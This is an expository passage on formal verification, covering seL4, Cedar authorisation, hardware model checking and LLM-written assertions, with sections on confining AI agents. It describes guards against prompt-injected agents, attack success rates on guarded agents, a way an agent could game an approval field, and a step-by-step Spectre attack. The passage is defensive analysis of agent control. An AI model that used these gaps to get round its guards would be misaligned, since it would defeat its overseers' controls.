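CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. seL4's page on its own proofs quotes an outside test that fed randomly generated programs to CompCert and other compilers. The testers found bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler optimises code, in every other compiler they tested but not in CompCert. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no wrong output from the version under development in early 2011.

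Refinement guarantees only that the software behaves in ways the abstract system allows. The scheduler above could run the same ready thread forever while the others wait, and it would still refine an abstract scheduler that may run any ready thread.

### Safety and liveness

Theorists call "something bad never happens" a *safety* property and "something good eventually happens" a *liveness* property. If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing has happened by some point in the run. No finite stretch of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

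The distinction between safety and liveness matters most for protocols, in which several machines cooperate by sending messages. Suppose a server hands out a lock that only one machine may hold at a time. The safety property is that two machines never hold the lock at once. The liveness property is that every machine that asks for the lock eventually gets it, which rules out a server that meets the safety property by ignoring all requests.

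To prove safety, one looks for an invariant of the whole system, including messages in transit. "At most one machine holds the lock" is true but too weak to serve as the invariant. It allows a state in which machine A holds the lock while a message granting the lock travels to machine B, and when that message arrives, both machines hold the lock. The invariant has to be that the number of holders plus the number of grants in transit is at most one.

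Proving liveness requires an argument like the variant that shows a loop finishes, along with assumptions about the environment. The lock server's liveness property is false if the network may lose every message or a machine may keep the lock forever. Liveness theorems therefore tend to depend on conditions that the real network may not meet.

### Integrity, confidentiality and noninterference

Security properties concern what one program can do to another on the same system. An older seL4 document defines integrity as no write without authority, and confidentiality as no read without authority. The second definition sounds sufficient until two programs share something. Suppose programs A and B draw memory pages from one pool:

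```
request_page():
    if free_pages > 0:
        free_pages := free_pages - 1
        return OK
    return FULL
```

A cannot read B's memory, but A's next request returns FULL if B has taken every page and OK if B has left some. B can therefore pass A a secret one bit at a time.

*Noninterference* rules this out by comparing two runs. Write s ≈ t if the states s and t look identical to A, meaning that its own memory and the answers it has received so far are the same in both. Let run(s, α) be the state reached from s when the programs take turns in the order α. If B is supposed to reveal nothing to A, the requirement is that, for all states s and t and every order α,

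s ≈ t implies run(s, α) ≈ run(t, α).

The shared pool fails this test. Suppose B holds no pages in s and all of them in t, and everything A can observe is the same in both states. Let α be a single turn in which A requests a page. A receives OK when the run starts from s and FULL when it starts from t, so the two final states look different to A. Giving each program its own pool fixes the problem.

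Neither run is wrong by itself, since FULL is a legitimate answer, so a test that examines one run at a time can't detect the leak. Refinement doesn't always preserve noninterference. A specification might allow `request_page` to return either OK or FULL in any state. The possible answers are then the same whatever B does, so the specification reveals nothing about B. The leaking code still refines this specification, because it gives only answers that the specification allows. To prove that the code preserves confidentiality, a proof has to either rule out such free choices or show that the code never uses a secret to make them.

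Most useful systems must let some information through. *Intransitive noninterference* allows it to flow only along authorised routes. For example, B may send data to an encryption component, which may send data to the network, but B may not send data to the network directly. In every version, the theorem covers only what the definition counts as observable, so it does not rule out timing leaks if the definition omits how long a call takes.

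### seL4

The seL4 microkernel has proofs of nearly all these properties. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware and controls what every other program may do with it. Trustworthy Systems completed the first proof, of functional correctness, in 2009, when the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. The project took around 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped.

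The proofs form a chain:

1. At the top are the security theorems, which concern an abstract specification of what each system call does.
2. A more detailed design refines that specification.
3. The C code refines the design.
4. The machine code that the processor runs refines the C code.

The team proved the first three links in Isabelle. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the last link was added, along with a proof of the "fastpath", an optimised route for messages between programs. For the last link, automatic tools compare the compiler's output with the meaning of the C code, so users need not trust the compiler. These tools include logic solvers, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* rates as less trustworthy than Isabelle.

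There are three security theorems. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn their information without authorisation. The theorems hold whatever the program does, even if an attacker wrote it, but they depend on how the system is set up. Integrity between two components fails if the installer gives one of them write access to the other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate domains. For some configurations, the team has also verified a program that sets the system up at boot from a written description of who may access what.

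seL4 reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now around 10,000 lines, since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every kind of unproved code around it. To find out whether the specification is what users want, the developers still run tests. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, still calls the breadth and depth of the verification unrivalled, though he is one of the kernel's developers.

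The developers publish the assumptions on which the theorems rest:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm processors it runs to about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
- The hardware works as documented, and the kernel manages its caches and address-translation buffers correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
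- The team has identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to work normally. Isabelle doesn't force this list to be complete, and the developers admit that readers have to trust them here.
- For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

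They add that the logic must be consistent and that Isabelle must have checked the proof correctly, but think these two assumptions are much less likely to cause trouble. They don't regard the assumptions as weaknesses, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. That is reasonable for 340 lines of assembly, but the assumption about devices is harder to meet.

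An AI agent that writes and runs its own code needs a machine on which that code cannot reach anything else. The integrity theorem suits this purpose well because it covers any program the agent might write. However, it is difficult to apply to a typical AI server, which has many processor cores, runs virtual machines and contains accelerators that access memory directly. The seL4 project lists its multicore version and its use of Intel's virtualisation hardware among the unverified configurations in which people have found bugs. An older seL4 list of verified configurations also excludes VT-d, the Intel hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. For now, the theorems are better suited to a small separate computer, such as one that holds an agent's credentials or records its actions, than to the server that runs the model.

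### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic code suits functional correctness proofs because its specification already exists. A published standard defines the algorithm in a few pages of mathematics, while fast implementations are long, intricate and different for each type of processor.

Tests are also unusually weak here. Software adds very large numbers in 64-bit pieces and carries from one piece to the next. Suppose the code mishandles a carry when two pieces add up to 2^64 − 1. Random pairs have that sum once in 2^64 times on average, so a billion random tests a second would take nearly 600 years on average to hit the case. An attacker who knows about the bug can construct numbers that trigger it.

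Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean through a tool called Aeneas. Pant explains that Aeneas translates an intermediate form of the program, produced by the Rust compiler, into mathematical functions. Rust's ownership rules make this possible by ensuring that when one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can access it. Aeneas can therefore translate a procedure that adds 1 to x in place into a function that takes x and returns x + 1. The proof then involves only values, not memory.

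Lean's developers say that the SymCrypt team verifies the code as its engineers wrote it, and that the proofs adapt when the engineers add optimisations for new processors. They quote Son Ho of the team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." They give no figures for how much of the library the proofs cover.

A correct implementation of a cipher is no more secure than the cipher itself, whose security usually depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A correct implementation also does not guarantee that a larger protocol uses the cipher properly. The developers of the messaging service Signal have joined the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers in a project to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

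Protecting stored model weights requires several of these properties at once. A laboratory that encrypts its weights needs correct encryption code, an authorisation system that decides which services may obtain the key, and a kernel that stops other programs from reading the decrypted weights in memory. A flaw in any of the three can expose the weights. Even if all three work correctly, a service with permission to read the weights can send them elsewhere unless another rule forbids it.

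### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A request to Cedar has four parts: the *principal* making the request, the *action*, the *resource* it affects, and a *context* with further details. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. Cedar authorises a request if and only if the request satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy (Torlak, 2026, *SymCert*).

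In March 2026, AWS began offering Cedar as a general control on AI agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the policies before the tool runs, but it can't check calls that bypass it.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS built the Cedar policy language twice. The team first wrote a readable model in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved seven properties of it in about 5,700 more. They proved, for example, that a satisfied forbid policy overrides any permit, that the order of policies doesn't matter, and that every evaluation finishes. They then wrote the version that customers run, which is nearly 16,000 lines of Rust and includes a parser, optimisations and helpful error messages.

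No proof connects the Rust code to the Lean model, so AWS relies on *differential random testing*, in which a program generates random policies, data and requests, gives them to both the code and the model, and reports any difference in the answers. The program first generates a schema, which lists the types of user, action and resource, and then produces data, policies and requests that fit it. With purely random inputs, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would be nearly useless. Pant says that about 100 million tests run each night and that AWS doesn't release a version until the code and the model agree.

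In testing, the Lean model answered in a median of 6 microseconds and the Rust code in 10, so speed was not the reason for the second version. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against shipping the Lean version because few programmers know the language and because Lean compiles to C, where a compiler bug could compromise memory safety. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the tools could not handle enough of Rust. The work on SymCrypt suggests that this limitation has eased since 2024.

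Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, the component that checks policies against a schema. One of them could have made the validator run forever. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs. Ten were disagreements between the Rust and Lean versions, and most of the others were in the parser and formatter, which have no Lean model.

Still, testing on this scale is weaker than a proof. If the two versions disagreed on one in ten billion of the generated inputs, a night's testing would have about a 1 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An attacker can also choose inputs that the generator would rarely produce.

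### One rule, every request

Suppose an online shop has an agent that can pay refunds by calling a tool named ProcessRefund, and the owner wants it never to refund $500 or more in a single call. This Cedar policy, which resembles the examples in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, expresses the limit:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessRefund",
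  resource
) when {
  context.input.refundAmount >= 500
};
```

Call this policy F. The owner's requirement becomes a theorem:

*For every set of policies P that contains F, every request r and every store of data σ: if the action of r is ProcessRefund and its refund amount is at least 500, then Cedar's decision on r is "deny".*

F places no condition on the principal or the resource, so r matches those parts whoever makes the request. The action and the amount match by assumption, so r satisfies F. Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every request, store and set of policies, the decision is "deny" if the request satisfies any forbid policy in the set. F is such a policy, so the decision on r is "deny".

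*AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that writes Cedar policies, defines "every request" as all the requests that the schema allows. The amount alone can take quintillions of values, since Cedar's numbers have 64 bits. The theorem doesn't refer to the agent, so it holds whether the agent misread a complaint or followed malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email.

The theorem also covers every set of policies that contains F, so it still holds if a colleague later adds a policy that permits refunds of any size. If the owner had instead written only a policy that permits refunds below $500, Cedar would deny larger ones by default, but only until someone added another policy that permitted them.

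A logic solver can do the proof for one particular set of policies. The owner writes a second set that permits everything except refunds of $500 or more, and asks whether the first set permits any request that the second does not. The solver either proves that no such request exists or returns an example. Torlak proved in Lean that five analyses of this sort always give the right answer if the solver is correct. The five proofs took one working day, though they build on about 21,700 lines of earlier proofs.

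Such checks catch mistakes that are easy to miss. In an example from AWS, a policy grants bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule grants a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the added condition makes the new rule look stricter.

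The refund theorem does not cover requests that contain no amount. According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If the refund amount is missing, F produces an error and is ignored, so a broad permit policy could allow the request. A schema that requires the amount fixes this, because Cedar's validator is proved to accept only policies that never cause a type error on requests that fit the schema.

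The theorem also depends on the refund tool paying the amount stated in the request. More generally, a rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. AWS distinguishes a customer's membership tier, which comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, from the tool's inputs, which the model writes. The limit in F works for any amount the model writes. But if a rule permitted large refunds whenever the model entered that a manager had approved them, the model could make that entry without any approval. One could still prove that no large refund goes through without the entry, but the proof would give no protection.

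### Rules about sequences of calls

Ten refunds of $499 would each satisfy the refund theorem, but Cedar cannot limit their total because it evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an agent performs an action, or keep a running total under a budget.

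Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved a theorem about rules of this kind. Their system checks an agent's tool calls against policies written in Lean, which can state that something held at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once before, or that it has held ever since some earlier event. They proved that, for every policy and every history, the checking program allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's mathematical meaning. Lean checks this proof once, when the policy is built, so no proof is needed at each call. Unlike Cedar, the system denies a call if any relevant rule produces an error. (On a related problem, Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified the action boundary of PocketFlow, a small agent framework, in Dafny.)

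On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed data in ways the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents made none. The theorem already implies the result for guarded agents, provided that every call goes through the checker and the checker receives accurate facts, so the task completion rates are more informative. Agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the guard and 70.9 per cent with it when the guard explained each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance.

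Authorisation is a safety property, however, and a guard that refuses everything satisfies it. Sankar and colleagues came close to this extreme on a second benchmark, which measures resistance to attack, by letting the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks in which the user directly asks for something harmful fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks require changing data. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the agents did as well as before, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

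The guard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from writing something harmful in its reply. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of guarded episodes in customer service and travel, compared with 41.0 per cent without the guard.

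## The properties proved of hardware

Chip makers adopted formal proof while it was still rare in software, partly because their mistakes cost more. A software company can send out a correction, but a chip can't be changed once it is in a customer's computer. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table in the division circuit was missing five entries. Intel estimated that random divisions would trigger the error about once in nine billion, so ordinary testing had little chance of exposing it. The company offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

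*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still describes errors found after manufacture as extraordinarily expensive to diagnose and fix. Chip makers therefore spend heavily on finding them earlier, and a company with such a budget can afford specialists in proof. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (Das, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification often takes up to 70 per cent of a project's resources.

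Circuits also suit model checkers, since they have finitely many states, and researchers have spent decades making these tools work on larger designs.

### States and how they multiply

Engineers usually verify a chip at the *register-transfer level* (RTL). An RTL design is code, in a language such as SystemVerilog, that describes the circuit's registers and the logic that computes their next values. A register is a small memory that keeps its value from one tick of the clock to the next. The circuit's state is the contents of all its registers.

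A circuit with n one-bit registers has 2ⁿ possible states, so five registers give 32. A basic 32-bit processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set, has 31 general-purpose registers of 32 bits each and a 32-bit program counter, for a total of 1,024 bits. The number of possible states, 2¹⁰²⁴, has 309 digits, and this leaves out the cache and everything else that programs cannot access directly. Engineers call this exponential growth in the number of states *state explosion*.

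Modern model checkers describe large sets of states with logical formulas and pass the formulas to a solver, instead of listing states one at a time. *Bounded model checking* determines whether any run of up to k cycles violates a property. It is good at finding bugs, but it misses an error that first appears in cycle k + 1. *Unbounded model checking* covers runs of every length and usually needs an invariant to do so, just as a proof about a loop does.

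The leading algorithm, IC3, tries to build the invariant itself. It returns either a run that violates the property or an invariant that another program can check (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *IC3-Evolve*), but it doesn't always finish. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46 problems in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition went unsolved.

*Equivalence checking* compares two versions of a circuit. Engineers use it after a tool turns RTL into logic gates or someone optimises a design by hand. The earlier version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. If each register in one version has a counterpart in the other, the checker only has to show that the two registers in each pair always receive the same next value.

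### One assertion about an arbiter

An arbiter decides which part of a chip may use a shared resource. Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, discuss one with two clients and five one-bit registers. The registers `req0` and `req1` record requests, `ack0` and `ack1` record who holds the grant, and `robin` records whose turn it is. At each tick of the clock:

- A client that is not requesting loses the grant.
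- A client that requests alone gets it.
- If both request and neither holds the grant, client 0 gets it when `robin` is 0 and client 1 gets it when `robin` is 1. Then `robin` flips.
- If both request at any other time, both grant bits flip, which passes the grant from one client to the other.

Client 0 should not be able to keep client 1 waiting. In words, if client 1 is requesting while client 0 holds the grant, client 1 must hold it one cycle later. Engineers write this as a *temporal assertion*, a statement about how signals behave over successive cycles:

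```
assert property (
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  req1 && ack0 |-> ##1 ack1
);
```

The second line makes the tool check the property at every rising edge of the clock, except during a reset. The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must too", and `##1` means "one cycle later".

Suppose the designer made a mistake in the last rule, so that `ack1` keeps its value instead of flipping. A bounded model checker would return this counterexample:

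| Cycle | req0 | req1 | ack0 | ack1 | robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In cycle 1, client 1 is requesting and client 0 holds the grant, so `ack1` should be 1 in cycle 2, but it is 0 and neither client has the grant.

Once the designer corrects the rule, the assertion is true, but a simple proof by induction still fails. The checker looks for any state that satisfies the assertion but leads to a violation. It finds the state in which both clients are requesting and both grant bits are 1. Both bits flip, `ack1` becomes 0, and the assertion fails.

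This is a *counterexample to induction*. It isn't a bug, because the arbiter can never reach that state after a reset. The assertion alone doesn't rule the state out, so the engineer adds a *helper invariant* that does:

```
assert property (
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  !(ack0 && ack1)
);
```

The helper is true after a reset, when both grant bits are 0. It stays true because a client that isn't requesting loses its grant, the third rule gives the grant to exactly one client, and flipping both bits when exactly one is on leaves exactly one on. The original assertion now follows, because `ack1` must be 0 if client 0 holds the grant. When client 1 is requesting, it gets the grant by the second rule if it requests alone, and by the last rule if both clients request.

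The helper excludes eight of the 32 states, and the arbiter can reach all the other 24. With so few states, a model checker could prove the assertion without the helper. Another method, *k-induction*, assumes that the assertion has held for k consecutive cycles instead of one. Here k = 2 would be enough, because no state leads to one in which both clients hold the grant. In a processor, unreachable states can follow one another for many cycles, and someone may have to invent dozens of helpers.

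### Drafting assertions

Engineers traditionally write the assertions by hand from a design document. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, tested whether language models could write them instead. Models were given plain-English descriptions of 79 assertions written by experts, and a formal tool checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the expert's. The best model, GPT-4o, wrote valid SystemVerilog 91.1 per cent of the time, but its answer was equivalent to the expert's in only 45.6 per cent of cases.

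One description required that data entering a queue eventually leave it. GPT-4o used a weak form of "eventually" that no run can violate, so a queue that never released anything would have passed.

*Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes an early agent, built at the chip maker Infineon, that carries out formal verification from start to finish. One model reads the design document and lists the properties to check, others write the assertions, and critics review them. A commercial model checker then tries to prove the assertions, and the agents examine any counterexamples. If the agents still disagree on an assertion after five rounds, a human steps in. The developers put the system's overall efficacy at around 40 per cent. On a round-robin arbiter, the checker proved between 22 and 50 per cent of the assertions that GPT-4o wrote, depending on the run.

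An assertion may go unproved because the design is wrong, the assertion is wrong, or the checker ran out of time. *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the system in which four agents analyze counterexamples. One extracts the signal values, another compares the assertion with the design document, a third traces the fault through the RTL, and the fourth checks that their findings agree.

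Across three runs on each of six designs, the checker proved between 31 and 92 per cent of the assertions that GPT-5 wrote. Coverage, roughly the share of the design that the assertions check, ranged from 41 to 94 per cent. Further unsupervised rounds didn't reliably help. On an automotive design, the number of assertions grew from 59 to 233 while coverage fell from 80.6 to 72.7 per cent. Advice from an engineer helped more, raising coverage of a floating-point multiplier from 64.7 to 92.8 per cent.

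Neither figure measures whether the assertions would catch a bug. Wu and colleagues tested this with 83 open-source designs, including processors, memory controllers and encryption circuits. Six models wrote assertions from the design documents alone. The researchers kept the assertions that the checker could prove true of the correct design, then ran them on 20 versions of each design, each with one bug added.

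Most of the assertions were valid code, and for GPT-5.2 the checker proved 22 of every 30. Yet the assertions from a single run caught only 5 to 12 per cent of the bugs, depending on the model. Merging the assertions from three runs raised this to 8 to 19 per cent. The assertions mostly checked shallow facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best in single runs, about 66 per cent of the design's logic fed into the signals its assertions mentioned, but the proofs depended on only 23 per cent.

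These models date from 2025 and received no feedback, so a current agent might do better. Still, a design could pass every assertion and contain most of its bugs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) also treats catching planted bugs as stronger evidence of an assertion's value than a proof on a correct design.

Wu and colleagues also gave models a faulty design along with its document. This helped on some small designs, where the model could spot the discrepancy between the two. It was harmful on larger ones, including a 16-bit processor, because the models wrote assertions that described the faulty behaviour as intended.

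### Proposing helper invariants

Writing helper invariants is a safer task for an AI than writing assertions, because a bad helper fails its check, as a faulty proof would. A bad assertion can give false confidence.

A language model can also propose helpers that are awkward for a model checker to express. Su and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two ways. One half stores r1 = a + b and r2 = c, and the other stores r3 = a + c and r4 = b. A cycle later, the circuit computes d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4, and the assertion is that d1 = d2. The proof needs the helper r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which a person can see at once. Standard IC3 has to build the same fact from clauses about single bits, and the number of clauses grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

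CIll gives GPT-5.2 a design's RTL and a counterexample to induction. The model proposes helper assertions, and a bounded check quickly discards many of the false ones. The system tests whether the remaining helpers exclude the counterexample, then looks for a complete proof. The model is not allowed to change the design or the original assertions, or to add assumptions.

Su and colleagues tested CIll on 222 checks that three small RISC-V processors execute their instructions correctly. Three conventional engines together proved 146 of the checks within five hours each. CIll proved 43 of the other 76, though one took longer than five hours. These were all the remaining checks for two of the processors, five for NERV and 38 for PicoRV32. The successful proofs used between two and 44 helpers. The formal description of an instruction set can itself contain mistakes, and a proof of the operating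 system xv6 exposed one in RISC-V's.

All 33 failures were on SERV, a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. An addition on SERV takes dozens of cycles, so the bounded check can't cover enough cycles to catch a false helper.

For PicoRV32's multiplication and division instructions, the checks replace the arithmetic with simpler operations. The proofs show that the processor sends the right operands to the right place, but they would not catch a division error like the Pentium's. When the researchers restored the real arithmetic, CIll failed. Multiplication is hard for tools that work bit by bit, so chip makers often verify arithmetic units in other ways. Soon after the Pentium error, AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved correct in a proof assistant.

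Peled and colleagues tested helper invariants on 109 smaller tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 94 with feedback from a checker, and six models together solved 98. Some tasks also served as worked examples in the prompts. When those tasks and their variants are excluded, the combined success rate across all set-ups was 84 per cent.

The AI approach solved 27 of 31 tasks within an hour. Each of the 31 was one that at least one of three conventional model checkers, one open-source and two commercial, couldn't prove in ten minutes. But only one of the 27 had been too hard for all three checkers, so a company that already owned them would have gained very little.

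None of CIll's three conventional engines was commercial, and two came from rIC3, the open-source checker in Peled and colleagues' test. In that test, rIC3 ran out of time on 18 of the 31 tasks, and at least one commercial tool proved 17 of those. A commercial tool might therefore be able to prove some of the processor checks that CIll was first to prove.

The two groups disagree about whether to show the model counterexamples. Peled and colleagues found that doing so made results worse, perhaps because the messages became too long. CIll removes irrelevant values from each counterexample and lets the model choose which signals to look up, much as an engineer would.

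AI can also improve the checker itself. Miao and colleagues had a model propose small changes to the rules of thumb that guide IC3's search. They kept only the changes that passed strict correctness tests, and the finished checker contains no AI.

### Writing and repairing designs

Models now also write RTL, and simulation does not reliably catch their errors. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites a finding that 44.2 per cent of the AI-written designs that passed every test in one benchmark failed formal verification. The paper proposes a method in which a model chooses each step in refining the specification into a design, Dafny verifies each step, and ordinary software translates the result into RTL.

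Das and colleagues planted 59 single-line bugs in six modules of BRISC-V, an open-source processor, and asked GPT-5.5 to fix them. They gave it the affected block of code, usually 200 to 300 lines. The model fixed 28 bugs from the code alone. When the researchers gave it the assertions that had failed, it fixed 30 of the other 31.

In one module, the bug reversed a condition, so the circuit acted as though data in its cache were missing. GPT-5.5 proposed changing an unrelated state when it had only the code, but found the reversed condition when it was also given one failing assertion. It received the assertion on its second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

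A module counted as "fixed" if all its assertions passed, so a patch could still be wrong in a way the assertions don't check. The researchers had the original modules, so checking the patched modules for equivalence with them would have been a stricter test.

Repair seems to depend heavily on good assertions. Tran's *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that generates both the properties and the repairs. The system reliably repaired only one of six designs, partly because of ambiguous specifications and errors in the temporal logic.

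### Timing leaks and Spectre

An RTL model includes the clock, so it can represent timing leaks that most models of software omit. For example, if a multiplier finishes early when one of its inputs is zero, anyone who can see when it finishes learns something about that input, even if it is secret.

To look for such leaks, an engineer can put two copies of the circuit side by side, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and assert that an observer sees the same thing from both in every cycle:

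```
assert property (@(posedge clk) done_a == done_b);
```

If the secret is 0 in one copy and 5 in the other, one `done` signal rises first, and the assertion that they rise together fails. This assertion expresses the hardware version of noninterference. Checking it takes much more computation because doubling the number of registers squares the number of states.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how fast processors guess. When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts which way the program will go and starts on the predicted instructions before it knows whether the guess was right. Consider this code, which checks an index before using it:

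```
if (i < len)
    y = b[64 * a[i]];
```

An attacker can exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of i, so the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an i beyond the end of *a*, chosen so that a[i] would be a secret byte elsewhere in memory.
3. While it waits for the value of len, the processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret and then reads the element of *b* whose position depends on it.
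4. The processor discovers the mistake and discards the results, but the element of *b* stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads from *b*. The fast one reveals the secret.

A verifier would correctly prove that this program never reads outside *a*. The proof uses the official description of the processor, in which a failed check means the read never happens. Spectre therefore undermined guarantees about software without exposing an error in any proof. seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same limit, since its hardware model leaves out timing. Even if a verified kernel confined an AI agent's code, the code could still learn secrets from another program on the same processor.

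One remedy is a *leakage contract*, which states what a processor may reveal. Let C(p, s) be the list of things that the contract allows to leak when program p starts in state s, such as the addresses it reads and the branches it takes. Let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe, including timing. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and all states s and t,

C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t).

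A programmer then proves that C(p, s) = C(p, t) whenever s and t differ only in their secrets. Together, the two proofs show that the attacker learns nothing about the secrets.

If the contract covers only instructions that the program executes, a processor vulnerable to Spectre violates it. When two states differ only in the secret byte, the correct execution skips the read in both, so C is the same. But after a wrong guess, the processor loads a different part of *b* into the cache in each case, so H differs. A weaker contract could also list the addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. The processor might satisfy this contract, but programmers would then have to prevent such reads from depending on secrets, for example by adding instructions that make the processor wait.

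Marco Guarnieri, Jan Reineke and colleagues developed contracts of this kind and proved them for several small open-source RISC-V processors, which run instructions in order with very little speculative execution. There appears to be no public proof of a leakage contract for a server processor, which executes speculatively far ahead and keeps hundreds of instructions in progress.

### AI chips and compliance mechanisms

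No published proof appears to cover a whole AI accelerator either. Chip makers routinely use formal tools on individual units, such as floating-point multipliers, but publish few details. The studies of AI agents above used designs much smaller than an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The design closest to an accelerator is a graphics processor in Wu and colleagues' collection, with about 6,000 lines of RTL.

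Even specifying an accelerator takes some care. Multiplying matrices, the accelerator's main job, involves adding long lists of rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order of addition. The specification must either fix that order or set a limit on acceptable error. A data centre with several customers also needs a proof that one customer's work can't reveal another's, including through timing.

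Some proposals for governing AI would build enforcement into the chips. A chip might report its location, keep a signed record of its work, or stop when its licence runs out. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that provably obeys such rules. The core of a licence mechanism could be quite simple:

```
assert property (
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  compute_on |-> licence_valid && cycles_left > 0
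);
```

This is a safety property of a small circuit, which model checkers handle well. The rest of the mechanism is harder because it has to store keys and verify signatures, which usually requires a separate security module. OpenTitan is an open-source design for such a module, and Das and colleagues tried two AI assertion generators on parts of it. The assertions passed or failed without any pattern, and the researchers couldn't use them.

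A proof about the RTL also doesn't cover physical attacks. Unlike the buyer of a Pentium, the owner of a licensed chip may want part of it, the licence check, to fail, and can disturb the power supply or cut into the package. A counter on one chip also can't detect that its owner has moved part of the work to chips without counters. These mechanisms are still mostly proposals and prototypes, and no public proof seems to cover one in a commercial AI chip.

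## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what the user wanted. As earlier sections showed, two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy the zlib theorem, and AI-written hardware assertions passed a model checker yet missed most planted bugs. Agents now write many specifications as well as proofs, so this limitation matters more than it did when experts wrote both by hand.

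### Four faults in a short specification

The program that finds the largest element of an array illustrates four ways a specification can be wrong. Its correct specification has the precondition n ≥ 1 and two postconditions: *m* is at least as large as every element (the bound), and *m* equals some element (membership).

A specification is *too weak* if it allows results that the user would reject. For example, a specification for finding the largest element of an array might require the result to be at least as large as every element, but not require it to be in the array. A program that ignores the array and returns the largest integer the machine can store would meet this specification, and the proof would be trivial.

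A specification is *vacuous* if no input meets its precondition. Suppose the author of a specification for non-empty arrays wants to assume that all the elements are different. She adds the precondition that a[j] ≠ a[k] for all j and k from 0 to n−1, but forgets to say that j and k must differ. When both are 0, the precondition requires a[0] ≠ a[0], which is false for every array, so every program meets the specification. The resulting theorem is a *vacuous theorem*, one that is true only because its conditions can never be met.

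A specification is *contradictory* if no program can meet it. This happens if the author types m > a[k] instead of m ≥ a[k] in the bound. The result must then be larger than every element and equal to one of them, which is impossible for any program that finishes.

Finally, a specification can be *precise but wrong*. Suppose the array holds daily changes in a share price, and the user wants the biggest move in either direction. For the changes 3, −8, 5, she wants −8, but the original specification requires 5. That specification has no logical defect and allows exactly one answer for each array, but it describes a different program from the one she wanted.

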